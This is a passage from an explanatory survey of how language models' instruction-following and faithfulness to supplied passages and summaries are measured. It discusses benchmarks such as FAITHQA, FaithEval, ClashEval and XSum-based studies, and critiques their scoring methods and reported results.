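Programs and judge models also complement each other in training. *VerIF* (2025) describes a model whose training rewards came from both. Removing the judge model from training lowered the score from 84.5 to 74.7 per cent on IFEval and from 72 to 59 per cent on CFBench, a Chinese benchmark that relies mainly on judge models. Removing the programs instead lowered the IFEval score to 81.7 or 76.2 per cent, depending on the variant, but barely changed the CFBench score.

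Someone has to write the list of questions, and the check misses any condition the list leaves out. For InFoBench, one expert wrote each request and its questions, and another checked them. For *XIFBench* (2025), a multilingual benchmark, GPT-4o wrote the questions, and two people checked the lists for a tenth of the requests to see whether each was complete and contained only what the request explicitly stated.

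### Omission and misinterpretation

In *Beyond Facts*, Hao, Yu and You (2025) also automated both steps for FAITHQA, a benchmark of 20,068 problems. They introduced the term "intent hallucination" for an answer that departs from the request, whether or not it is true. An answer can do this by omission, leaving a constraint unaddressed, or by misinterpretation, responding to something the user did not ask or supply. FAITHQA tests for misinterpretation with requests that refer to a missing document. It tests for omission with Fact QA, which asks for lists of things that meet several conditions, and Creative Writing, which asks for stories and poems.

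Their formal definition starts from *C*(*q*), the set of constraints in a request *q*. Ideally, the probability that a model gives to each possible answer depends only on those constraints:

$$P(\cdot \mid q) = P(\cdot \mid C(q))$$

Intent hallucination occurs when the model in effect answers a different set of constraints, *Ĉ*(*q*), in which one of the original constraints is missing or replaced.

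This defines the fault by its cause, a misreading of the request, but a marker can see only the answer. Some of the paper's own examples don't fit that cause very well. One question asks for three European explorers who had sailed round the world by 1700 and were not born in England or Portugal. GPT-4o listed Ferdinand Magellan first, with the remark "Although originally from Portugal". Hao and colleagues take such remarks as a sign that models know when they are omitting something, in which case the constraint wasn't missing from *Ĉ*(*q*). They also found that models often failed to write poems with exactly eight words in each line. They attribute this to the way models divide text into tokens, which would make it a lack of ability rather than a misreading. The definition works better as a description of answers that break constraints for any reason, which is how it is used in scoring.

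### Constraint Score worked by hand

Hao and colleagues have GPT-4o extract the constraints and sort them into three classes. Mandatory constraints concern location, time, subject or action. Important ones concern qualifiers or quantity. Everything else is optional, and the paper gives exclusions as an example. A judge model then decides whether the answer meets each constraint. The weights, which are in the appendix, are 3 for mandatory, 2 for important and 1 for optional. If a request has *n* constraints of each class and the answer meets *s* of them, the Constraint Score is

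$$\text{CS} = 10 \times \frac{3s_m + 2s_i + s_o}{3n_m + 2n_i + n_o}$$

where *m*, *i* and *o* stand for the three classes. Hao and colleagues read a score of 9 or more as strong adherence, 7 to 8 as partial satisfaction, and anything lower as a sign of major intent hallucination.

Another of their questions asks, in essence, for explorers who circumnavigated the globe, "particularly from Spain". Suppose a model answers with Magellan alone. Magellan led a Spanish expedition but came from Portugal, and he died in the Philippines in 1521, before the voyage ended. A generous marker might still credit him with the circumnavigation, as many popular accounts do, but a strict marker would not.

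| Constraint | Weight | Generous marker | Strict marker |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer names an explorer | 3 | met | met |
| The explorer circumnavigated the globe | 3 | met | failed |
| The explorer was from Spain | 3 | failed | failed |
| Constraint Score | | 10 × 6/9 = 6.7 | 10 × 3/9 = 3.3 |

Juan Sebastián Elcano, the Spaniard who brought the expedition's last ship home, would score 10 with either marker.

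The table treats "from Spain" as a location, which makes it mandatory. A judge model could just as reasonably classify it as a qualifier with a weight of 2, which would make the two scores 7.5 and 3.8. The phrase may not be a requirement at all, since "particularly from Spain" could express a preference, but the paper's worked example restates it as "the explorers must be from Spain". The same answer can therefore score from 3.3 to 7.5, depending on how the judge model interprets the request and on its information about Magellan.

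Treating exclusions as optional is a more serious problem. In the question about explorers not born in England or Portugal, the subject, the circumnavigation and the date each have a weight of 3, the number of explorers has 2, and the birthplace, as an exclusion, has 1. Suppose GPT-4o's other two explorers were correct and the marker gave Magellan credit for the voyage. The answer would then score 10 × 11/12, or 9.2, which counts as strong adherence, although the paper presents it as an example of omission. An answer that named Ann Doyle would lose just as few points, even though the museum visitor expressly asked the model not to name her.

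Hao and colleagues chose the weights intuitively. They argue that the weights reflect each class's importance and counterbalance its frequency, since mandatory constraints are the most common and optional ones the rarest. But giving the most common class the highest weight increases its share of the score. If a request has four mandatory constraints, one important and one optional, the mandatory ones make up 67 per cent of the constraints and 80 per cent of the weight. They mention an experiment with other weights but give no results from it.

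The weights don't affect the share of answers with full marks, because an answer must meet every constraint to get a perfect score. This share is also closer to what matters to a user who wants every condition met.

### Results for the models of 2024

Hao and colleagues tested seven models on random samples of FAITHQA. For Fact QA, they used 150 questions for each combination of topic (culture, history or technology) and difficulty. Questions with up to four constraints are "easy", and those with more are "hard". The table shows the percentage of answers that received full marks, averaged over the three topics for Fact QA.

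| Model | Fact QA, easy | Fact QA, hard | Stories, easy | Stories, hard | Poems, easy | Poems, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 54 | 44 | 53 | 22 | 44 | 35 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 41 | 31 | 41 | 20 | 35 | 25 |
| LLaMA3-70B | 52 | 62 | 36 | 22 | 51 | 51 |
| LLaMA3-8B | 51 | 41 | 32 | 17 | 33 | 20 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 44 | 30 | 43 | 25 | 60 | 59 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 48 | 33 | 43 | 21 | 48 | 45 |
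| Mistral-7B | 28 | 12 | 12 | 4 | 9 | 4 |

Across all the Fact QA questions, the share of fully correct answers ranged from 20 per cent for Mistral-7B to 57 per cent for LLaMA3-70B. Stories were harder, and no model got full marks on more than 38 per cent of them. The models all date from 2024 or earlier, and Hao and colleagues didn't include any reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, so the figures are probably a poor guide to current models. They also don't reliably rank the seven models tested. When Hao and colleagues compared the models in pairs across all six FAITHQA tasks, none of the differences in the share of perfect answers was statistically significant.

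A model can also have a higher average Constraint Score than another model but a smaller share of fully correct answers. On Fact QA, Mistral-7B averaged 7.15 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 6.73, but 37 per cent of Claude's answers were fully correct, compared with 20 per cent of Mistral's.

Hao and colleagues also checked the facts in the Fact QA answers that did not receive full marks. Across the six groups of questions, an average of 47 per cent of these answers were factually accurate for GPT-4o and 74 per cent for GPT-4o-mini. The averages were 79 per cent for LLaMA3-70B and 90 per cent for LLaMA3-8B. Because the larger model in each pair had the lower percentage, Hao and colleagues concluded that factual checking becomes less effective as models grow.

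By their own definition, the figures support the opposite conclusion. If 47 per cent of GPT-4o's flawed answers were accurate, the other 53 per cent contained a factual error, compared with only 26 per cent for GPT-4o-mini. GPT-4o would then have made factual errors in about 27 per cent of all its Fact QA answers and the smaller model in only 17 per cent, which would be surprising. It is more likely that the column is mislabelled and actually gives the share of flawed answers that *did* contain a factual error, in which case the conclusion follows. Either way, roughly half of GPT-4o's flawed answers contained no factual error, so a fact-checker would not have caught them.

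Hao and colleagues also found that models failed most often on the subject or action of a request, and less often on details such as time, location and quantity. In InFoBench, numerical constraints were among those models met least often. The results may differ because the studies used different measures. For InFoBench, Qin and colleagues calculated the share of constraints of each type that a model met. Hao and colleagues appear to have calculated the share of responses with a violation of each type. Nearly every request has a subject and an action that a model can get wrong, but many don't specify a time or a place.

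### Agreement with human raters

To validate Constraint Score, Hao and colleagues had people grade 1,000 answers, half from Fact QA and half from Creative Writing. They compared these grades with Constraint Score and with the marks of a plain judge model, which rated how well each answer addressed the request overall, from 1 to 10. The mean squared error (the average squared difference from the human grades) was 0.50 for Constraint Score and 4.72 for the plain judge, which correspond to typical errors of about 0.7 and 2.2 points.

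However, the raters were instructed to calculate the Constraint Score themselves by deciding whether the answer met each listed constraint. The raters and the automatic method therefore used the same kind of list and the same formula, while the plain judge used neither. Its instructions described the three classes of constraint, but not how to calculate a score from them. A plain judge that agreed with the raters about every constraint could still have given a different mark, because it had not been told to give an exclusion a third of the weight of a mandatory condition.

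The low error is good evidence only that GPT-4o, given a list of constraints, marks them much as people do. The comparison can't show that the list is right, that the weights are sensible, or that the total matches what a user would think of the answer. A fairer test would be to ask people who had never seen the rubric which of two answers better met a request, and then check which automatic score matched their choices more often.

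Hao and colleagues also describe the plain judge as biased, because its marks averaged 0.73 points below the human ones. But a constant shift of 0.73 would contribute only 0.53 (its square) to the squared error of 4.72. Most of the error came from scatter, with some marks much too high and others much too low. Constraint Score was more lenient than the human raters, averaging 0.47 points above them, even though both followed the same rubric.

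### More conditions, fewer complete answers

Each added condition gives a model another chance to fail. If the model meets each condition independently with probability *p*, it meets all *k* of them with probability *p*ᵏ. With *p* at 95 per cent, it would fully satisfy about 77 per cent of requests with five conditions and 60 per cent of requests with ten.

In InFoBench, the best model met 90.1 per cent of the requirements in the easy requests, which have 2.74 on average, and 89.1 per cent in the hard ones, which have 6.29. If its failures were independent, it would have fully satisfied about 75 per cent of the easy requests and only 48 per cent of the hard ones. In practice failures probably cluster in a few difficult requests, which would make both figures higher. A model will almost inevitably satisfy fewer requests in full as conditions multiply, even if it meets each condition equally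 well. It is a separate question whether the model also gets worse at each condition because there are more of them.

Hao and colleagues claim that the share of perfect answers "consistently declines" from easy to hard questions, but their tables show that it usually does, not always. In Fact QA, the share rose in five of 21 comparisons (seven models on three topics). LLaMA3-70B improved from 48 to 66 per cent on culture and from 52 to 63 per cent on history, and GPT-4o improved from 42 to 53 per cent on technology. The other two rises were one percentage point each.

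Fact QA is also a poor test of the effect, because when Hao and colleagues built the dataset, they gave more conditions to questions about obscure concepts than to questions about well-known ones. A model may have done worse on the questions with more conditions because it knew less about their subjects.

Creative Writing avoids this problem because its constraints come at random from a list of 40 and don't depend on knowledge of rare topics. All seven models wrote fewer perfect stories when given more constraints, and GPT-4o's share fell from 53 to 22 per cent. The smaller models also wrote clearly fewer perfect poems, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet's share fell only from 60 to 59 per cent and LLaMA3-70B's stayed at 51. Their average Constraint Scores for poems rose slightly. Adding conditions therefore seems to do more harm in some tasks than in others, though the paper doesn't explain why poems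 are less affected.

In a 2025 experiment, Pyatkin and colleagues used programs to mark models' answers. They gave five models, with 8 billion to 405 billion parameters, requests with up to five constraints each. The models fully satisfied between 6 and 26 per cent of the requests. Of the fully correct answers, 54 per cent were to requests with one constraint and only 2 per cent to requests with five.

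Simple multiplication could account for this apparent collapse. Suppose that equal numbers of requests had one, two, three, four and five constraints, and that a model met each constraint with probability 0.44 however many others there were. It would fully satisfy between 15 and 16 per cent of the requests, as the five models did on average. Of its fully correct answers, 57 per cent would have one constraint and 2 per cent would have five. Pyatkin and colleagues don't give the actual mix of requests, so this match could be a coincidence. Still, their figures could arise without the models getting worse at individual constraints as the number grew.

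A cleaner test would keep the task fixed and add constraints one at a time. FollowBench, a benchmark that Qin and colleagues describe as a parallel effort to their own, does roughly this. It relies on judge models, and *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026) uses it to cover instructions that code cannot verify. To separate the two effects, an evaluator would have to check after each addition whether the model still met the original constraints it had met at first.

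Training on requests with many constraints seems to help models follow instructions. Pyatkin and colleagues found that training on up to five or six constraints per request gave better results than training on three or fewer, even though requests in IFEval have at most three constraints and those in IFBench at most two.

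## How is faithfulness tested when a question must be answered from a supplied passage?

A request to answer from a supplied passage also sets a condition, but compliance is harder to check than with a word limit because a language model has often already learned the answer. Suppose a user supplies an article about the United States declaring war on Germany in April 1917 and asks whom the country fought in the First World War. The reply "Germany" agrees with the article, but the model might have given the same reply without it. Researchers call what a model learned in training its parametric knowledge, because training stores it in the model's parameters. To tell whether a model used the passage or its parametric knowledge, a test needs passages for which the two lead to different results.

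### Changing what the passage says

In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) edited the passages, for example by replacing "Germany" with "Taiwan" throughout an article, and asked the questions again. The model's answer should then change to "Taiwan", but a model that relies on memory will still answer "Germany". They counted only questions that the model had answered correctly from the original passage, to exclude those that were too hard for it.

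If *p*ₒ is the share of altered passages for which the model gives the original answer, and *p*ₛ is the share for which it gives the substitute, the memorization ratio is

$$M_R = \frac{p_o}{p_o + p_s}$$

A model that gave the original answer for 20 passages out of 100, the substitute for 50 and something else for 30 would have a ratio of 20/(20 + 50), or 29 per cent. The ratio excludes the 30 other answers, so a ratio of zero doesn't mean the model always followed the passage.

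Longpre and colleagues mainly tested T5, a Google model. A version they had trained on questions from Google searches gave the original answer for up to 20 per cent of the altered passages, and a version trained on questions about news did so for up to 75 per cent. The rate rose with model size, which ranged from 60 million to 11 billion parameters. However, many of these errors came from training the models with one retrieved passage per question. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) reports rates below 3.6 per cent on the Google questions and 8.5 per cent on a set of trivia questions for a model trained to read many passages at once.

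Swapping one name can also leave a passage that no longer makes sense, because the rest of the article may still fit Germany better than Taiwan. People who looked for the answers found the expected one in 82 per cent of the altered passages and 91 per cent of the originals.

Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026), in *MemoReason*, avoided this problem by taking the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles on famous subjects, such as the Apollo programme, and replacing the people, places, dates and numbers with invented ones. They used rules to keep the totals and the order of events consistent. The model therefore has no learned answer to give, and nothing it learned contradicts the passage. The same is true of the lighthouse at Carrow Point, which no model can have learned about in training.

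All nine models tested did worse on the invented passages. The best, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, fell from 95.7 to 92.3 per cent, so its error rate rose by nearly 80 per cent. But among wrong answers to questions that required some reasoning, only 1 to 3 per cent matched the answer for the real subject. Familiar material therefore seems to make a passage easier to work with, but models seldom ignore the passage altogether. The experiment doesn't rule out that the models did worse simply because unfamiliar names are harder to keep track of.

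### FaithEval's three kinds of passage

A passage may also contain no answer to the question, or two different ones. *FaithEval* (Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of about 4,900 questions that covers both cases, as well as false passages.

About 2,400 of the questions come with a passage that doesn't contain the answer. One of these questions is whether more commuters in Dallas carpooled or took public transport in 2009. The passage gives both shares for 2015, but for 2009 it gives only the share who drove alone, so the right answer is "unknown". A model that answers "carpooling" has used the wrong year or guessed.

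Another 1,500 questions come with documents that contradict each other. One question asks for the tiger's name in the novel *Life of Pi*. One document calls the tiger Richard Parker, as the novel does, and the other calls it William Shakespeare, so the right answer is "conflict".

The remaining 1,000 are multiple-choice science questions, each with a passage that supports a false answer. One asks why a tree branch floats on water, and its passage describes wood as magnetic. On this test, "Wood is magnetic" is the right answer and "Wood is buoyant" is wrong.

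GPT-4o wrote or edited the passages. A smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, then checked that each passage supported the intended answer and no other. For the first two kinds of passage, three crowd workers repeated this check, and Ming and colleagues kept an item if most of the workers approved it. For the false passages, Ming and colleagues relied on a program to search each passage for the words of the answer.

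Ming and colleagues tested 18 models released by September 2024. In every request, they told the model to use only the information provided. In requests with a missing answer, they also told it to reply "unknown" if the passage had no answer, and in those with contradictory documents, they told it to reply "conflict". The table shows the percentage of correct replies for the first two designs and each model's rank for the third.

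| Model | Answer missing | Documents contradict | Rank on false passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 62.1 | 94.4 | 2 |
| GPT-4o | 59.7 | 93.2 | 17 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 46.8 | 85.5 | 18 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters | 47.9 | 56.3 | 15 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 37.6 | 37.2 | 6 |
| Gemma 2, 27 billion | 54.6 | 24.9 | 13 |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 50.3 | 27.1 | 14 |
| Phi-3-medium, 14 billion | 7.4 | 4.0 | 9 |
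| Phi-3-mini, 3.8 billion | 6.3 | 2.6 | 1 |

Phi-3-mini ranked first on false passages and last on the other two designs, which makes sense if it tends to give whatever answer the passage seems to offer. Such an answer is scored as correct when the passage supports a false answer, but as wrong when the right reply is that there is no answer or that there are two. Averaging the three scores would hide this difference, so they are better read separately.

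When the passage lacked the answer, larger models usually did better than smaller ones in the same family, though Cohere's 104-billion-parameter Command R+ scored slightly lower than its 35-billion-parameter Command R. When the passage was false, the smaller Llama and Phi-3 models ranked above the larger ones, while the larger Gemma and Cohere models ranked one place above the smaller ones. The results support only the conclusion that Ming and colleagues draw, that larger models are not necessarily more faithful.

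GPT-4o answered 96.3 per cent of the science questions correctly with no passage. With a false passage, it gave the answer the passage supported in only 47.5 per cent of cases. Some of these failures may be due to flaws in the passages. The one about wood mentions a mild attraction to magnets and shipbuilders who thought magnetised wood helped with stability, and includes the claim that magnetism "adds an extra layer of intrigue" to why a branch may float. A reader would probably not agree that, according to this passage, branches float *because* wood is magnetic. The program that checked for the answer's words couldn't detect this problem, and the request did not include "unknown" as an option.

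Such items probably don't explain most of the drop. People chose the intended answer 95 per cent of the time on a sample of the items, and most models showed a similar drop on the 68.9 per cent of passages that contained the answer word for word.

The contradictory documents were not hard to understand when read separately. Command R, for example, answered 88 per cent of the questions correctly from the edited document alone and 81 per cent from the original alone, but it detected the conflict between them only 44 per cent of the time.

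Scoring replies by keyword also causes some problems. Ming and colleagues tried a looser rule that also accepted other expressions of "unknown", including any reply containing "not", a word that can easily appear in an ordinary wrong answer. This raised Phi-3-medium's score from 7.4 to 25.3 per cent but changed the scores of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet by less than a percentage point.

A model that always replied "unknown" would get full marks on the first 2,400 questions. Researchers therefore also need to test the same instructions on ordinary passages. When Ming and colleagues tested the instruction about conflicts this way, accuracy fell from 90 to 85 per cent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 85 to 83 per cent for GPT-4o.

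FaithEval is still used, though not always in full. *Thomson* (2026), which describes a model intended partly for legal work, uses only the 3,900 questions where the answer is missing from the passage or the documents contradict each other.

### Scoring correctness and faithfulness separately

FaithEval accepts one answer per question, so it tests little of the rest of a longer reply. If a user asks where the band One Direction is from, the model might give the expected answer, London, and add Mullingar in Ireland. The addition is true, but the supplied passage doesn't mention it. Adlakha, BehnamGhader and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Correctness and Faithfulness of Instruction-Following Models for Question Answering*, use this example to argue for two scores, one for whether the reply meets the user's need and one for whether the passage supports everything in the reply.

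Adlakha and colleagues collected human ratings of 1,800 answers from Flan-T5, Alpaca, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. Raters judged 1,200 answers for correctness and accepted 961 of them, or 80 per cent. They judged a separate 600 for faithfulness, and 544 remained after the researchers dropped those with an irrelevant passage. The passage fully supported 85.3 per cent of these, partly supported 9 per cent and did not support 5.7 per cent at all. Because raters judged different answers for correctness and faithfulness, the ratings can't show how often an answer was correct but unfaithful.

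The researchers then looked for automatic scores that agreed with the raters. For correctness, they chose recall, the share of the words in a reference answer that appear in the model's reply. "One Direction are from London, England" contains both words of the reference answer "London, England", so it gets full marks despite the extra words. For faithfulness, they proposed K-Precision, where K stands for the knowledge in the passage:

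$$\text{K-Precision} = \frac{\text{words in the answer that also appear in the passage}}{\text{words in the answer}}$$

K-Precision is easy to calculate by hand. In the lighthouse leaflet, Ann Doyle is the keeper and the lamp goes dark "in 1891, when geese flew into the lantern and broke the glass". Five possible answers score as follows if we ignore capitals and punctuation.

| Answer | Words found in the leaflet | K-Precision | Does the leaflet support it? |
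|---|---|---|---|
| Geese flew into the lantern in 1891 and broke the glass. | 11 of 11 | 100% | yes |
| Ann Doyle broke the lantern glass in 1891. | 8 of 8 | 100% | no |
| Geese never broke the lantern glass in 1891. | 7 of 8 | 88% | no |
| Birds damaged the lantern in 1891. | 4 of 6 | 67% | yes |
| A winter gale broke the lantern glass in 1891. | 6 of 9 | 67% | no |

The answer that blames the keeper gets a perfect score because all its words appear in the leaflet. Adding "never" to a sentence reverses its meaning, but only one word in eight then counts against it, and none would if the leaflet contained "never". The faithful answer about birds paraphrases the leaflet, so it scores no better than the false one about a gale. Adlakha and colleagues acknowledge that a model could get a high K-Precision by copying the whole passage, and that recall may not distinguish a statement from its negation.

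K-Precision nevertheless agreed fairly well with the raters, with a rank correlation of 0.50, where 1 would mean perfect agreement on the order and 0 no relation. GPT-4, used as a judge model, reached 0.55, which is still only moderate, and GPT-3.5 reached 0.24. An older measure that also penalises an answer for leaving out words of the passage had a correlation of −0.10, as might be expected, since a short answer should leave out most of the passage. K-Precision probably did this well because these models added material more often than they rearranged the passage's words into something false.

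On the full set of questions from Google searches, Flan-T5 had a K-Precision of 94 per cent, compared with 65.5 for GPT-3.5 and 69.4 for Llama 2. Its recall was lower, at 54 per cent against 58 and 59. Adlakha and colleagues see this as a trade-off between correctness and faithfulness, but their evidence is mixed, because Flan-T5 scored highest on both measures on HotpotQA, where a question requires information from at least two passages. Flan-T5's answers were also much terser. On the Google questions, 41 per cent of them matched the reference answer word for word, compared with 1.4 per cent of GPT-3.5's. A wordier model uses more words of its own, which lowers its K-Precision even if the passage supports everything it says, so some of the gap may reflect style.

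The study also shows why a test with unanswerable questions should include answerable ones. Adlakha and colleagues told the models to reply "I don't know" if the passage didn't contain the answer. Given an irrelevant passage, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 each did so for 98 per cent of the Google questions, and would have seemed nearly perfect if tested only this way. But when the passage did contain the answer, GPT-3.5 still declined 47 per cent of the time and Llama 2 58 per cent.

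### Do newer models follow the passage or their training?

By 2024, the leading models often replaced their own correct answer with a wrong one from the passage. *ClashEval* (2024) found that when the model's own answer was right and the passage was wrong, GPT-4o adopted the passage's error 61 per cent of the time and Claude Opus 31 per cent. When the passage was right and the model's own answer was wrong, both models took the passage's answer about 90 per cent of the time.

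*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) tested newer models on 450 questions, mostly about films, books and other creative works. Each question came with one false sentence, such as one naming the wrong director of a film. In one condition, the model saw the sentence and the question together. In another, it first answered the question without the sentence and then saw the sentence as a new source that disagreed. For 100 of the questions, the model was also told either to use only the document or to use its own knowledge. The table shows how often, in per cent, each model gave the false answer.

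| Model | Sentence and question together | After answering first | Told to use only the document | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99 | 85 | 100 | 8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 98 | 84 | 100 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98 | 96 | 100 | 12 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 85 | 73 | 100 | 51 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96 | 53 | 100 | 71 |

The instruction made the biggest difference for most models. Models were also less likely to switch to the false answer if they had already answered the question, especially when the subject was famous. After answering first, Claude switched for 95 per cent of the obscure subjects and 72 per cent of the famous ones.

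These figures somewhat overstate how easily a document overrides what the models have learned. Without any document, GPT-5.5 answered only 62 per cent of the questions correctly and Claude 52 per cent, so in many cases there was no correct answer to override. But even for famous subjects, both models followed a false sentence 99 per cent of the time when it was supplied together with the question.

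Other evidence suggests that telling a model to use only the document doesn't always work well. Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025), in *Task Matters*, gave models the same kind of instruction with longer passages and four possible answers. GPT-5.2's accuracy was about 31 percentage points lower when the passage contradicted the model's training with an implausible claim than when the passage agreed with that training. One such claim was that a dance party made the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars.

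Task difficulty probably explains much of the difference between the two studies. Jeripity Venkata's sentences answer the question in almost its own words, so a model only has to repeat a name. Sun and colleagues had models interpret a passage and then choose between its answer and the one they had learned. When they asked models to copy out the sentence containing the answer, contradictions between the passage and what the models had learned had little effect. Repeating the passage in the request also helped models stick to it, about as much as explaining why the two disagreed.

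A false passage's plausibility seems to matter more when a model is free to reject the passage. When Sun and colleagues told GPT-5.2 to rely on its own knowledge, it answered 89 per cent of the questions correctly if the passage agreed with that knowledge, 72 per cent if the passage contradicted it implausibly, and 34 per cent if the passage contradicted it plausibly.

In *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) found something similar without telling models which source to prefer. They tested five recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5, on questions that all five could answer correctly without a passage. With most sets of false passages, the models usually adopted the false answer. FaithEval's passages were the exception, which Luo and colleagues suggest is because overtly false claims are easy to resist. They also wrote more believable passages for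 university-level questions in psychology, economics and health, and these misled the models more often. A model's FaithEval score is therefore a poor guide to how it responds to a plausible false passage.

The wording of a request can affect the answer as much as its content does. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) gave 31 freely downloadable models false statements such as "The capital of Poland is London." For some models, replacing a plain question with the opening "Of course, the capital of Poland is" changed the rate of answers from memory by at least 80 percentage points. Expanding the false statement into a coherent passage made every model more likely to follow it.

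Larger models relied more on memory in these experiments, as they had in 2021. This was partly because the smallest models had never learned some of the facts, so they had no remembered answer that could conflict with the passage. Small models are easy to mislead. In *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026), three small models answered 2,350 questions from misleading passages. They gave the planted answer 60 per cent of the time and the correct answer only 4 per cent of the time. Most of the remaining responses were other errors.

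Facts that change over time may be a particular problem. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that whether a fact is liable to change or open to dispute predicts a model's resistance to the passage better than how well known its subject is. This is unfortunate for users, who often supply a recent document because the facts have changed. Jeripity Venkata found that a subject's popularity mattered and the number of edits to its database entry did not, but the questions in that study concerned facts that rarely change, such as who directed a film.

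A model can report both what the passage says and the answer it learned in training, and point out that they disagree. About a third of the replies that Luo and colleagues collected mentioned the conflict, and GPT-5.4 mentioned it most often. Gemini and the two downloadable models noted it considerably more often in their written reasoning than in their replies, so a user who saw only the reply would often have missed it.

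Scoring by keyword works badly on replies that give both answers and object to the passage, because the keywords for both answers appear. The scoring rule in *Cited but Unused* (2026) at first discarded these replies as undetermined. When the researchers counted them, they found none from models with fewer than 7 billion parameters and one from a model of that size. Such replies made up a quarter of the results for the larger Qwen2.5-14B.

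## How is faithfulness tested in summaries?

When a question has one right answer, a program can search the reply for it. But two good summaries of the same article can share hardly any words, and an error can turn up in any clause, so researchers have to compare the whole summary with its source. They must decide how large a piece to check at a time and how to combine the results into one score.

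### An experiment with BBC articles

In 2020, researchers usually scored summaries with ROUGE, which counts the words and word sequences a summary shares with one written by a person. Maynez and colleagues wanted to know how often summaries contained material that the source articles did not support, and whether ROUGE could detect it.

"On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization" used XSum, a collection of 226,711 BBC articles. The journalist's introductory sentence serves as the reference summary for each article, and a summarising program sees only the rest. Four programs were trained on about 204,000 of these article-summary pairs. One could copy words from the article, and another used information about the article's topics. The other two were transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. One transformer started from BERT, a model Google had already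 trained on a large amount of general text, and the other started from random settings.

Three trained annotators then read 500 articles, each with the four programs' summaries and the journalist's sentence. They marked all text that the article did not support, ignoring the quality of the writing. Maynez and colleagues counted a summary as hallucinated only if all three annotators had marked at least one word in common. The table gives percentages of summaries, except for ROUGE-1, which measures overlap in single words on a scale of 0 to 100.

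| Writer of the summary | Any unsupported content | Misrepresents the article | Adds outside material | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying program | 75.3 | 19.9 | 63.3 | 30.0 |
| Topic-based program | 78.5 | 17.7 | 71.5 | 30.9 |
| Transformer, random start | 79.3 | 19.1 | 68.1 | 32.3 |
| Transformer, started from BERT | 73.1 | 16.9 | 64.1 | 38.4 |
| BBC journalists | 76.9 | 7.4 | 73.1 | |

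The journalists' own sentences contained unsupported material more often than those of the best program. The opening of a news article often gives facts that the rest doesn't repeat, so this is not a fault in the journalists' writing. But training on such sentences rewarded the programs for adding similar material, whether or not they had the information to get it right. The rates of misrepresentation are better evidence of the programs' own weaknesses, because all four misrepresented the article more than twice as often as the journalists did.

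Requiring all three annotators to agree probably lowered the figures. The percentages in the table amount to about 1,531 of the programs' 2,000 summaries, or 77 per cent. For a later check on truth, Maynez and colleagues used 1,869 summaries with at least one marked hallucination, or 93 per cent. The larger number presumably includes summaries that only one or two annotators marked.

Maynez and colleagues argued, plausibly, that if hallucination is a problem in one-sentence summaries, it must also be a problem in longer ones, which are harder to write. But the rates for one-sentence summaries probably don't apply to longer ones. The researchers chose the BBC articles partly because a program can't do well on them by copying sentences. *FEQA* (2020), which introduced another way of scoring summaries, notes that programs that copy sentences are largely faithful, and that errors become more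 common as a summary shares less wording with its source. A rate above 70 per cent is therefore specific to an unusually difficult dataset and to programs that are now obsolete.

### Why word overlap missed the errors

The copying program's summary began "UKIP leader Nigel Goldsmith has been elected as the new mayor of London". It got the first name and party of Zac Goldsmith, the Conservative candidate, wrong, as well as the election result. The summary still scored 45.7 on ROUGE-1, well above the best program's average of 38.4, because it shared so many words with the journalist's sentence.

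Across all the annotated summaries, the rank correlation between ROUGE and the annotators' judgements of faithfulness was only 0.16 to 0.20, depending on the version of ROUGE. BERTScore, which also gives credit for words with similar meanings, did no better, at 0.19. Most of the reference sentences contained material that was not in the article, so better word matching would not have solved the problem. A program would score higher by guessing the journalist's additions than by keeping to the article.

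Maynez and colleagues had more success with entailment, which compares the summary with the article rather than with the reference summary. They took a classifier trained to recognise whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither, and applied it to each article and its summary. Its scores had a moderate correlation of 0.43 with the annotators' judgements of faithfulness, more than twice the figure for any version of ROUGE.

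The classifier accepted too many summaries. It found entailment for 41.8 per cent of those by the BERT-based program, whereas the annotators found only 26.9 per cent faithful, and its figures were also higher than the annotators' for the other three programs and the journalists. One reason may be that it was trained on pairs of sentences but applied to whole articles. The paper is also inconsistent about the direction of the test, stating in one place that a good summary should entail its article and in another that the article should entail the summary. Only the second tests faithfulness, since a summary that entailed its article would have to contain everything in it.

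For each article, Maynez and colleagues also used the classifier to choose whichever of the four programs' summaries the article most strongly entailed. Of the chosen summaries, 31.5 per cent were faithful, compared with 26.9 per cent for the best program alone. But the average ROUGE-1 score fell from 38.4 to 35.9, so anyone judging by ROUGE would have thought the more faithful set was worse.

### Three ways to check one summary

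The lighthouse leaflet is short enough to work through these methods by hand. Suppose a model summarises it like this:

> Ann Doyle kept the lighthouse at Carrow Point for nineteen years from 1874. The lamp went dark once in that time, in 1891, when a gale broke the lantern glass.

The gale is the only error, since the leaflet blames geese.

An entailment checker can estimate whether the leaflet entails each sentence of the summary. The sentence about Doyle should pass and the one about the gale should fail, so the leaflet supports one sentence out of two.

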